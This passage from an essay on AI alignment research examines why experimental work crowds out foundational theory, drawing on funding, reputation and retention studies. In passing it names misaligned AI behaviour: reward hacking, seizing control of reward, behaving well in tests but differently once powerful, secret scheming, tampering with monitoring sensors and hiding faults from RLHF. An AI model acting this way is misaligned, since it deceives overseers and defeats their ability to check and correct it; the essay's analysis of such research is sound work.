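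The economists collected cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 and matched them with survival data for 201 groups of patients, defined by the type and stage of their cancer. The number of trials fell steeply as survival improved:

| Patients | Five-year survival | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has returned | Very poor | Over 17,000 |
| Cancer that has spread widely | About 10% | Nearly 12,000 |
| Cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | About 10,000 |
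| Cancer that has not spread | About 70% | Just over 6,000 |
| People without cancer (prevention) | – | Under 500 |

Early cancers may offer fewer scientific opportunities or a smaller market. The economists used blood cancers to test this possibility. For leukaemias and lymphomas, regulators accept measures such as blood-cell counts as *surrogate endpoints*, early signs that stand in for survival, so trials can be short even when patients live for years.

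At a given survival rate, blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers, and among blood cancers, better survival did not mean fewer trials. Where survival was very poor, and trials would have been short anyway, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers. This makes it less likely that blood cancers had more trials overall just because they are easier to study.

A preference for short trials may be reasonable, because patients also benefit from getting a drug sooner, so Budish and colleagues compared public and private funders. When five-year survival was ten percentage points higher, there were 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials, and the number of privately funded trials fell by a further 4.4%. Public funders paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that had a known sponsor and lasted more than 20 years. All six drugs that US regulators had approved for preventing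 cancer relied on surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

The economists estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long trials, a loss of $89 billion if each year is valued at $100,000. The estimate includes losses that would occur even if companies were as patient as society would like, so it doesn't measure the harm done by short-sighted companies.

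The data are also missing the sponsor for about half the trials. Barker, in *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions*, compared the registry with a larger one, found systematic differences, and recommended against using it to decide policy.

The companies may behave this way because their managers are impatient or because of how patents work. A US patent lasts 20 years, usually counted from when a company invents a drug rather than when it starts selling it. Ignoring extensions, a three-year trial leaves 17 years of protected sales, while an 18-year trial leaves two. The study cannot show which explanation matters more. Heidi Williams, one of the economists, said in MIT News' *Study: Firms "underinvest" in long-term cancer research* that the finding "doesn't mean that the private firms are doing anything wrong", given their incentives.

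Frontier labs don't depend on patents to profit from alignment research, so if patents account for most of the difference between public and private funders, the study is weak evidence about AI companies. The results for public funders may be more relevant. Public funders had no shareholders to satisfy, yet they responded to longer trials about two-thirds as strongly as companies did. Governments and charities that fund AI safety research may likewise reduce the preference for quick results without removing it.

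Better surrogate endpoints would help with long research in medicine or AI safety, but only if they predict the outcome that matters. A drug may lower a blood marker for prostate cancer without helping patients live longer. Similarly, jailbreak tests on today's models may not predict the behavior of much more capable systems.

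## Looking respectable to other scientists and the public

philip_b's last reason, that type-2 research seems less fringe to many people, was probably more important in 2020 than it is now. Members of Congress and technology executives discussed superintelligence openly in the autumn of 2026, so a scientist who mentions it no longer sounds eccentric. But theorists still have few places to publish work that a university would count towards a job, and this remains a reason to choose experiments.

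A fringe reputation can hinder a scientist regardless of how good the research is. Universities hire and promote people largely for their publications, so a subject that reviewers find odd is a risk for anyone who wants a permanent post. Doctoral students need supervisors who will accept their topics, and professors need students and collaborators. Scientists also have to explain their jobs to relatives and strangers who ask.

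Researchers can have good reasons to care about reputation, though. One commenter on *Classification of AI alignment research* pointed out that research can do good without solving the problem, by convincing people that the problem exists or by improving the field's standing so that more people join. The commenter also warned that a field could grow up around the wrong problem and solve that instead.

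### Restating the problem for machine learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, and a few established academics later took up similar concerns. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom popularised the example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. Most academics stayed away. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's late-2025 article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently they dismissed the field as "very fringe".

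*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) noted that computer scientists also had no habit of writing about the harm their inventions might do. Although MIRI's first technical research agenda was by then more than five years old, the paper reported no known agenda of that kind that explicitly discussed AI's existential risk to humanity at length.

The best-known attempt to bring these concerns into ordinary machine learning is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed AI systems, and used a cleaning robot as their running example. They thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence, which tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. The last column of the table gives each problem's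 rough counterpart in the debate about superintelligence.

| Problem | The cleaning robot | With superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it | Destroys whatever its goal leaves out |
| Reward hacking | Switches off its vision so that it sees no mess | Seizes control of its own reward |
| Scalable oversight | Must learn what to throw away when people can rarely check | Does work that no person can judge |
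| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | Tries something that nobody can undo |
| Distributional shift | Uses habits from an office in a factory | Behaves well in tests and differently once it has power |

The first two rows are mostly old concerns in a form that a machine-learning reviewer would accept. But recasting the concerns this way also changed which ones people studied. Researchers kept the problems that existing systems already had in a small version. MIRI's agenda was about decision theory, logical uncertainty and how an agent can trust a smarter successor. None of these has a row, since a cleaning robot, for example, doesn't design its successor. The list also included safe exploration and distributional shift, which machine-learning researchers were studying for their own reasons.

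Respectability can't be the whole explanation for this change. MIRI published its own machine-learning agenda in the same year, covering several of the same problems, and it had never tried very hard to please reviewers. Neural networks were also improving quickly, which gave everyone a reason to study them. The paper and others like it don't seem to have converted many theorists. By McAleese's count, the number of foundational researchers rose slightly between 2015 and 2020 while the rest of the field tripled.

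### What academics think of the field now

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to be suspicious of the AI safety community, as they would be of somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". She says safety is now a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years.

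These are the impressions of a few people, not a survey, and popularity with students isn't the same as respect from colleagues. Running experiments doesn't guarantee a good reputation either, because type-2 work has its own critics. Much of the new interest is in mechanistic interpretability, and some academics who study language processing complain that the newcomers ignore the usual academic venues and reinvent existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called this surge of interest "misguided". Other critics have compared research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its users, with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, whose researchers saw what they hoped to see.

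Theorists probably find it harder to look respectable, because so much of their work appears on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, its more selective offshoot. Krueger wrote that claims on LessWrong lead some established academics to think its users are very confident and know very little. Transformer gives as examples of unsupported claims that AI systems will be rational agents and that they might base decisions on what other, imagined AI systems would do. Both ideas are close to the subject of agent foundations. A jailbreak experiment posted on LessWrong at least has numbers that a sceptic can check.

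When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or were too busy. Some think the forums are better. A former neuroscientist, commenting on *Publish or Perish*, a LessWrong post about publishing for academics, called peer review "an insane slowdown" compared with getting responses in the comments. Speed matters most to people who expect powerful AI soon, and even the fastest conferences take about three months.

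Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, tried to explain how the community holds together by studying its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that people who came from effective altruism and the study of existential risk now form a single "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. In their example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the forums in the evenings. Such a person can get training, ideas, friends and a career from the same few hundred people, and may care more about their opinion than a professor's.

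A community like this has to rely on trust. Alex Altair, who recently hired for the agent foundations group Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes the same reliance on reputation in Ahmed and colleagues' study and warns that everyone may come to think alike. It proposes that researchers document their claims and share their materials publicly, so that outsiders can challenge them. Experimenters could release code and data, but researchers making conceptual arguments often have nothing to release beyond the argument itself.

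### How unusual papers fare

Some evidence supports scientists' worry that unusual work will hurt their careers. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) summarised a study of 1,056,936 research articles from 2001. Wang and colleagues published the full study the next year. They called a paper novel if it cited two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, such as a mathematical logic journal and an ecology journal. A new pair added more to a paper's novelty score if the two journals had little in common. Only 11% of papers had any new pair, and they called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field.

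Highly novel papers appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor, a measure of how often other scientists cite a journal's recent articles, than similar papers with no new pairs. Their citation counts also varied more. Over 14 years, their odds of being among the 1% most cited papers in their field were 40% higher. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of this, then about 14 in every 1,000 highly novel papers reach the top 1%, instead of 10. That benefits science as a whole, but it does little for the researchers behind the other 986 papers, which on average appeared in less prestigious journals.

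The delay may matter more to a young scientist. Highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited in the first three years after publication, and became more likely only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to do so. A postdoctoral job often lasts two or three years, so a novel paper may look like a failure when its author applies for the next post. The recognition also tended to come from other fields, while hiring committees are usually made up of people in the author's own field. Novel papers also take longer to get through a journal, according to Information Matters' *Higher Novelty, Longer Handling Process* (2022), which drew on about 700,000 publications.

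It is less clear how far this applies to type-1 research. A paper can have unusual references without having a fringe subject. An interpretability paper that borrows from neuroscience could score as highly novel, while a theorem that extends earlier theorems about agents might not score at all. The lower impact factor also doesn't prove that editors reject novel work, since some authors may not submit to the best journals. Results that theorists post on forums won't appear in the data.

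*An Alignment Journal*, a post by the founders of a new journal for alignment research, describes the gap that such theorists face among existing publication venues. According to the post, traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature. Machine-learning conferences overemphasize short-term capabilities and rarely support work from outside computer science. Workshops don't provide the formal publications that researchers need for their careers. Forums are fast, but only the most popular posts get close attention from experts, and universities don't reward anyone for giving it.

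The founders' remedy is to pay reviewers. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, twice that for an excellent review, $100 for each week they finished ahead of a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Someone who wrote the summary and an excellent review of a 20-page paper in two weeks would earn $1,500 (2 × $500 + $200 + $300). The founders recognised that this might look strange to other academics.

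They worried about appearances in other ways too. The first announcement, also titled *An Alignment Journal*, promised a home for careful foundational work too rigorous for a blog post and unsuited to a conference. A reader asked whether the journal would accept very abstract philosophy, where many of the deepest questions seemed to lie. The reply was that "even a slight perception of softness" could hurt a new journal in a mathematical field. Another reader thought that phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" would make ordinary academics think the announcement wasn't meant for them. So although the project was set up to help neglected theory, concern for its reputation gave it a reason to begin with the theory that looked most like mathematics.

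### Legible and illegible problems

The wish to look respectable draws researchers toward problems that outsiders understand. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that the problems outsiders don't understand are more in need of work. Dai calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can recognise it, and *illegible* if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system that they can see has a serious unsolved problem, but they may well release one if they don't notice the problem. Researchers and funders often miss these problems too, so few people work on them.

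Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company won't release a powerful system until it resists jailbreaks, and that the system also has a subtle fault that only a few theorists understand. At the present pace, the jailbreak work will take six years and fixing the fault will take seven, so the public will be exposed to the fault for a year. Ten more researchers then become available. If they join the jailbreak work and it takes four years instead of six, the public will be exposed to the fault for three years. If they work on the fault instead, and it is fixed in five years, the system will be released without it.

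Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have little value, or even do harm by bringing the release forward. But making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

The example depends on the company being willing to delay the release. One reader doubted this, expecting competition to lead companies to release a system even if someone had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. If that reader is right, the jailbreak work doesn't affect the release date, and the extra researchers only reduce the number of faults in the released system from two to one.

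Paul Christiano's defence of his work on RLHF suggests another reply, that solving a legible problem may be a step towards solving an illegible one. Researchers may have to learn to align today's models before they can align much stronger ones. Dai would dispute the details of this dependence and how promising the existing methods are, and would also ask Christiano whether some even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

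Another commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* distrusted the form of the argument, which is that people should not make an obvious improvement because others will respond badly to it. The usual answer is that "good things are good". The commenter objected instead to legible work that makes an illegible problem worse, with RLHF as the main example. Presumably the concern is that a model trained for human approval may learn to hide its faults. Whether work makes an illegible problem worse is a more useful test than Dai's, since it depends on what a particular method does to a model and requires no forecast of how executives will behave.

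Dai's distinction also doesn't match the one between type-1 and type-2 research. Building a model organism of deception is type-2 work, and it may turn a worry that sounded like science fiction into something a minister can watch. By Dai's reasoning, that is among the best things a researcher can do. But *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* also lists decision theory and metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true), and it is hard to imagine an equally vivid demonstration for those.

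Dai ended that post with a different suggestion, which came from a discussion with a reader. Dai thought it might be more effective to persuade leaders that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers can see, so solving the visible ones isn't enough. In the comments on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai added that alignment work at AI companies is almost by definition work on legible problems, but allowed exceptions for people who can explain why theirs is not. The weakness of these arguments is that nobody can check a claim to have found a problem that others can't understand, and a confused theorist would make the same claim.

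### Status inside the forums

Abstract work may be the prestigious choice among daily LessWrong readers. The Alignment Forum admits new members only after existing members trust them, and its moderators say that doing alignment research for a living isn't enough. One LessWrong commenter wrote that a community with no agreed standard of rigour rewards new research directions with catchy names, mathematics that impresses without supporting a useful claim, philosophical insights not backed by experiments, and winning the approval of insiders. Another observed that people gain standing by pointing out an important new difficulty, such as the possibility that an AI system will tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it.

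Others remember the opposite pressure. One replied that researchers used to say openly that the real problems were too hard and that they had to eat and have friends, so they would work on something vaguely related. Another, who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over two years, thought the vast majority had chosen comfortable problems.

Both accounts could be true of different groups, since a person can admire theory while testing chatbots for a living. But if admiration on the forums strongly influenced careers, more than about 2% of the field would be doing foundational work. After Abram Demski left MIRI, his standing on LessWrong brought him some monthly pledges rather than a salary.

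Forum prestige may have more effect on which theories people work on. A theorist without academic reviewers or experiments depends on the judgement of a few dozen peers, who may overvalue clever new obstacles and undervalue the dull work of checking old proofs. Harwood and Gillen's discovery of the flaw in the natural latents proof is an encouraging exception.

### Superintelligence in late 2026

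Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and wrote on X on 8 September 2026 that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked there, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within days. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The ban would be permanent, and a new Cabinet-level department would police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

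The bill has not become law, and in September the Republican leaders of Congress showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent. Talking about extinction can still damage a person's credibility. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make "extreme predictions" usually undermine themselves. Sanders expected some people to call him an alarmist.

But a subject that senators, executives and most of the public take seriously is no longer fringe. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in the autumn that it was hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, also reported a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *A Genealogy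 of AI Safety* estimates that government spending on the field overtook philanthropic spending around 2023.

Agent foundations has gained much less from this than one might expect. The proposals in Congress include an off switch for every AI system, a pause and a ban, and supporting them doesn't require a better decision theory. Hubinger and Marks are themselves experimenters. A researcher can now tell a stranger that their job is to stop superintelligence from killing everyone, and spend the day training and testing language models. When philip_b wrote, type-2 research seemed less fringe partly because its practitioners could avoid mentioning that risk. They no longer need to avoid it, but that doesn't give them a reason to switch to theory.

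The clearest gain is the new journal. *The Alignment Journal*, a post describing its staff and scope, lists Vanessa Kosoy as a senior editor and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on AI safety at OpenAI, as an adviser. The journal especially welcomes work on agent foundations and moral philosophy, despite the earlier fear of seeming soft. A submission should make a claim that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The editors will reject benchmark papers without review, as well as tests of model capabilities that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance. Much type-2 research would fail these requirements, so theorists have an easier time here than they usually do.

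The journal began by inviting selected authors and planned to open to everyone in October. It has not had time to earn a reputation with hiring committees. Authors can't publish the same work in another journal or conference, so a young theorist who sends a paper there gives up the chance to publish it somewhere a committee already knows.

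## How funding and hiring select for work with visible results

philip_b's four reasons all concern what draws people into type-2 research. Funders and employers also affect who is still there a few years later, and they tend to keep people with visible results. A field can therefore fill up with easy work even if nobody in it chooses easy work for money, comfort or reputation. *The Field of AI Alignment*, which John Wentworth posted in December 2024 and called a postmortem, argues that this selection is the largest reason most AI safety researchers work on problems he considers beside the point.

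### Alice and Bob

Wentworth imagines two newcomers who have just finished computer science degrees. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system's answers to reflect its internal knowledge even when people can't check them. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. By the end, Alice understands much better why ELK is hard, correctly sees that she isn't making progress toward a solution, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small but tangible results and feels that he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

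Nobody in this story behaves badly. The funders can easily see that Bob has produced something, but they can hardly measure how much it helps humanity survive. If Alice had stayed, she might have burned out, or the funders might have noticed she had no results and stopped paying her. After many such cases, most of the people left are working on easy problems, whether or not those problems are valuable.

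Wentworth calls this *streetlighting*, after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He assumes that most of the field is streetlighting, links to earlier posts that argue for this, and says that answering every researcher's defence would take hundreds of pages. He therefore uses Alice and Bob to explain the pattern without trying to prove that it exists. He also accepts that the easy problems might be the right ones to work on, since selection would favour them whether or not they were.

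Streetlighting and type-2 research are different categories. In the comments, Wentworth largely exempted interpretability, which makes up a fifth of McAleese's headcount. He thought most interpretability work was poor, but that the field might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as seems to be left. He called model organisms and scalable oversight basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people.

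### A model of who remains

A small calculation shows how strong this kind of selection could be. The numbers are invented. Start with 50 people in each kind of research, and suppose that 80% of type-2 researchers and 50% of type-1 researchers stay on from each year to the next. If nobody joins, the numbers after t years are:

type-2: 50 × 0.8^t

type-1: 50 × 0.5^t

| Year | Type-2 researchers | Type-1 researchers | Type-2 share |
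|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 40.0 | 25.0 | 62% |
| 2 | 32.0 | 12.5 | 72% |
| 3 | 25.6 | 6.3 | 80% |
| 4 | 20.5 | 3.1 | 87% |
| 5 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 91% |

Each year the ratio of type-2 to type-1 researchers grows by a factor of 1.6 (0.8 ÷ 0.5), so after five years it is more than ten to one, even though no theorist has become an experimenter. The calculation does not include the value of the research, so the result would be the same whether one theorist were worth a hundred experimenters or theory were worthless.

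Real fields also recruit, so the next table adds newcomers at the end of each year. It shows the position after five years, changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the model | Type-2 researchers | Type-1 researchers | Type-2 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 | 1.6 | 91% |
| 65% of type-1 researchers stay each year | 16.4 | 5.8 | 74% |
| 10 newcomers a year in each kind | 50.0 | 20.9 | 70% |
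| 20 newcomers a year, split like the existing field | 62.8 | 11.6 | 84% |
| 19 newcomers a year in type-2 and 1 in type-1 | 80.3 | 3.5 | 96% |

An equal intake limits the imbalance, because each group stops changing size once its newcomers replace the people who leave. With ten newcomers a year in each group, type-2 settles at 50 researchers (10 ÷ 0.2) and theory at 20 (10 ÷ 0.5), so type-2's share never rises above about 71%. In the fourth row, where newcomers learn whatever the existing researchers can teach them, each theorist who leaves also reduces the number of future theorists, so type-2's share keeps rising towards 100%.

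The last row comes closest to the real field. Its two groups eventually settle at 95 and 2, so type-1 research makes up 2.1% of the total, almost the same as the 2.0% from McAleese's headcount. So even if theorists did leave this much faster, only about one newcomer in twenty could be starting in theory. If both groups kept people equally well, about one in fifty would be starting there. Unequal retention makes the imbalance 2.5 times as large in this model, but most of the imbalance has to come from what people do when they arrive. Retention has even less effect in a growing field, because more of the researchers are new.

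### What is known about who leaves

It is unclear whether anyone has measured retention by type of research in AI safety. McAleese counted each organisation's staff but did not follow individuals, and MATS's alumni survey doesn't separate theorists from experimenters. McAleese's count of foundational researchers fell after 2023 at a rate that would mean 74% stayed each year if nobody joined. But the entire fall came from the closure of MIRI's team, and at least one member, Abram Demski, continued to do theoretical research.

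Some of the people who replied to Wentworth had felt this pressure themselves. One had spent months at a time working on the hard version of the problem, alone and without funding, and had burned out each time. Another thought that almost all junior researchers focus on producing papers for too long, and would personally have stopped sooner if short grants had not required visible progress. A third blamed discouragement as well as money, saying that when MIRI gave up on agent foundations, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed. People with such stories had more reason than most to reply, so these comments don't show how common the experience is.

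Better data exist for biomedical research. Haggerty and Fenton (2018), in *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, followed 1,496 scientists who won their first major grant from one of the NIH's institutes between 2003 and 2010. By 2016, 57% had won another grant of that kind. Across the NIH, first-time grantees drop out fastest four to five years after their first award. If the other 43% dropped out at a steady rate over five years, about 89% would stay each year, so the model's 50% would be very harsh for scientists at that stage. People living on six-month grants may well leave faster.

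Losing people isn't always bad for a field. *Early-career setback and future career impact* discusses the possibility that early failure screens out less determined researchers, so that those who remain go on to do better. This is less reassuring in Alice's case, because she leaves after judging her own progress correctly, not because she lacks determination. Losing people like her leaves the field with some stubborn theorists who are right and others who haven't noticed they are stuck.

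### Advisers, engineers and courses

Ideas are selected in a similar way to people. Wentworth imagined Sam, the head of an AI lab, who wants to win the race to AGI but also needs a safety strategy. Sam may want political cover, or he may be sincerely worried but prone to rationalising. He consults two prominent thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer believes that alignment is very difficult and that racing is incompatible with it. Paul's views might, on a generous reading, sometimes permit racing. Sam adopts Paul's views, and the version that spreads through the company is even more favourable to racing than the original.

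Sam listens to the adviser whose opinions allow the company to continue, so this can happen even if Paul never adjusts his opinions to please anyone. Wentworth offered the story as a hypothetical and gave no evidence about how any company chose its strategy. It is still plausible, and one of the post's sharpest critics agreed that labs have real incentives to think alignment is easy.

Hiring could have a similar effect. One commenter pointed out that labs do engineering-heavy alignment research and therefore look for very good engineers. These engineers can make immediate progress on a problem they are given, so the job never requires them to spend long asking whether the problem matters for superintelligence. The commenter thought that not asking this question was a much more common failure than finding a hard problem and avoiding it. This account fits MATS's interviews with employers, who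 mostly wanted Iterators.

Courses may start this selection even earlier. Another commenter complained that BlueDot, whose introductory course is commonly recommended to newcomers, had dropped its module on agent foundations. Three-fifths of the reading for a shorter unit on why alignment is difficult was about RLHF and a closely related method.

### Carol

Someone might avoid a hard problem before any funder has judged them, and selection by funders can't explain that. Wentworth illustrates this with an invented character, Carol, who is also interested in ELK. She notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to watch it. People would then miss some failures and be unable to fix them, and they might train the system on false readings. Carol wonders whether one could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors, but she sees nowhere to start and within seconds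 goes back to something easier.

Her reasons come afterwards. She may claim that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, or that solving an easier version will still bring useful progress. She may also say that her work is only for near-term AI, which can then solve the harder problem. Most often, Wentworth thought, she doesn't consider the matter at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful. He saw little point in arguing her out of any one reason, since she would soon find another.

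A little evidence for this comes from outside alignment. According to Wentworth, a workshop in which people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt very reliably produced the same convenient assumptions. But a commenter who teaches this kind of exercise sometimes deliberately tries to bring people to the point where they have no ideas left. The commenter had noticed that people usually go quiet then, and that the real thinking seems to happen during the quiet, so they may be about to have a new idea.

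Carol's story is hard to test because a researcher who had carefully concluded that near-term work was the best available plan would give the same reasons. Paul Christiano's defence of his work on RLHF is an example. If every such argument counts as a rationalisation, no researcher could show that Wentworth had misjudged them. One reviewer of the post disliked it for this reason, calling it "armchair psychologizing" about opponents.

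### Is the easy work the wrong work?

A year after *The Field of AI Alignment* appeared, LessWrong users reassessed it in the site's annual review of older posts. Thomas Kwa gave it minus four points, in a review that *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* listed among the more interesting ones. He agreed that streetlighting is sometimes a problem, but thought that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was a correct decision to work on tractable problems.

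The joke about the keys can illustrate Kwa's point, again with invented numbers. Suppose the drunk thinks there is a 20% chance that he dropped his keys under the streetlight and an 80% chance that he dropped them in the park. If they are under the light, he has a 90% chance of finding them there. In the dark park he has only a 10% chance. His chances of success are:

under the light: 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%

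in the park: 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%

He should look under the light, even though the keys are probably in the park. The park is the better choice only if the chance that they are under the light is below 10%. Much of the disagreement between Wentworth and his critics is about how high this chance is. The drunk in the original joke knows he lost his keys in the park, and Wentworth is nearly as sure that most prosaic work won't help with superintelligence.

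Researchers also disagree about which problems are the hard ones. One commenter observed that every theorist lists different core problems, and that Christiano once published 27 points of disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Most people must therefore be wrong about what the hard problem is, and someone who refuses to leave one may spend years on the wrong thing. The commenter guessed that such stubbornness had historically been as large a problem in alignment as streetlighting (choosing problems because they are easier to work on), which would make Alice's departure healthy.

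Another reader thought Alice might have left too early. This reader found Wentworth far too confident in treating it as clear that she could make no progress and that Bob's work on debate was irrelevant. A proof that a whole class of solutions must fail would be a good reason to abandon it, but the existing objections to ELK and debate are not such proofs, and people often give up on a method at the first apparent obstacle.

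The researcher Leo Gao agreed that most prosaic work was basically streetlighting but objected to the conclusion that the whole field had gone wrong. Gao argued that most work in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. Poor work and bad incentives therefore don't show that good work is missing. Gao's main example was progress in AI capabilities. Wentworth accepted the general point but replied that in alignment the most popular work was poor too, so newcomers were learning from the wrong examples.

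### Recruiting physicists

Wentworth blamed the field's condition mainly on its recruitment. He believed that student clubs linked to effective altruism had been the main way into alignment, and that their typical members, science and engineering undergraduates from ordinary universities, lacked the skill to see how to approach the hard problems. He wanted the field to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, and he wanted them to form a mostly separate community that would reward progress on hard problems instead of whatever the rest of the field rewarded.

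A commenter with access to MATS's figures replied that only about 20% of recent fellows had been undergraduates and that student groups ranked sixth among its sources of applicants. Kwa also said the post was wrong about the fellows' technical backgrounds. These figures don't show how people first heard about alignment, since someone who joined a club at 19 might apply years later on a friend's recommendation. But they make it hard to believe that the programme is full of average undergraduates.

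Kwa thought that about 80% of the post was someone who likes physics-style approaches complaining that the average researcher had different taste. Wentworth argued in defence that physicists know a great deal of applied mathematics. People usually find a way into a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they already understand, so knowing more mathematics gives them more chances. He thought people could learn most of it by self-study. Another commenter asked whether anyone had checked that physics postdocs make progress on these problems, rather than just spending longer looking at them. Wentworth's evidence was mostly his impression of the people at ILIAD, a theory conference where, he wrote, participants saw ways to tackle the hard problems and many were making progress.

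The people the post praised were divided over it. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of ILIAD's organisers, was uncomfortable with the compliment. He considers theoretical research neglected and potentially crucial, but he found blanket dismissals of mainstream work silly and feared that insulting mainstream researchers would make it harder to win support for theory. He called research on oversight and debate vitally important, which would make Bob's project one of the field's best. Vanessa Kosoy, another theorist associated with the conference, liked the post.

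### Longer grants

If short grants push people like Alice out, longer ones might keep them in and encourage them to try harder problems. The best-known evidence comes from biology, where Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large nonprofit, tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. It funds "people, not projects", according to *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding*, and supports them for seven years or more. Ordinary NIH grants have short review cycles, require results that the scientist has specified in advance, and are hard to renew after a failure.

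The economists studied 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and followed their work until 2006. These scientists were already well regarded, so comparing them with average NIH grantees might have shown only that HHMI chooses well. The economists therefore gave more weight to NIH scientists whose earlier records resembled those of HHMI's appointees, then compared how much each group changed. If HHMI's scientists had gone from two highly cited papers a year to four, for example, while similar NIH scientists went from two to three, the economists would attribute only one of the two extra papers to HHMI's rules.

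Azoulay and colleagues found that HHMI's scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group. Their research also changed direction in ways that suggested they were exploring new subjects. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* adds that the HHMI scientists' outcomes varied more, as one would expect if they were taking more risks. Azoulay told MIT News that a scientist has to believe that "short-term failure will not be punished".

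The study is good evidence that funding rules can change what scientists attempt, but it can't show which rule matters, because HHMI combines a long horizon, freedom to change plans and detailed feedback. Its selectors may also have spotted promise that doesn't appear in publication records, in which case some of the later success would have come anyway. High-impact papers are also visible results, even if HHMI waits longer for them. A theorist who spends seven years becoming less confused but publishes little that others cite might disappoint even a patient funder.

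Most funders have a reason not to copy HHMI. In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom (2024) used an economic model of contracts in which the scientific community sees results but can't see how hard a scientist worked or how risky the project was. Suppose a hard-working scientist succeeds 90% of the time on a safe project and 20% of the time on a risky one that would be far more valuable. If every success earns the same reward, the safe project pays 4.5 times as much on average. Making the reward for the risky project 4.5 times as large would equalize the averages, but the scientist would still earn nothing in four cases out of five, and few people can live on such an uncertain income. Paying scientists who fail would solve this problem, but it would also pay scientists who did no work, because funders can't tell the two apart.

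Alice is in this position. Her honest report that she has made no progress looks much like the report of someone who barely tried. HHMI can trust its scientists because they have long track records. Alice has none, so such grants would suit Demski or Wentworth better than a newcomer. A reader of Wentworth's post raised the same problem, that if good work has nothing to show for years, funders can hardly tell whom to support, and anyone who wants to persuade them has little evidence to offer.

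A more modest change is to lengthen ordinary grants. *From improvised to intentional* describes a National Cancer Institute programme that gave new investigators two years of support beyond the usual five. It reports that their success rate in winning a second major grant rose by nearly 40%, to almost 35% by the fourth year. This shows that more time can help people stay in research, but not that they used it for riskier work. A commenter on Wentworth's post who was connected with MATS wanted to give some of its fellows one or two years to explore without six-month grant deadlines.

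Suppose again that one newcomer in twenty starts in theory, and that longer grants make theorists stay as long as experimenters do. In the retention model, theory's share of the field would eventually rise only from about 2% to 5%. To raise it further, funders would have to persuade more newcomers to start in theory or experimenters to switch to it.

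## Whether type-2 research deserves the people it attracts

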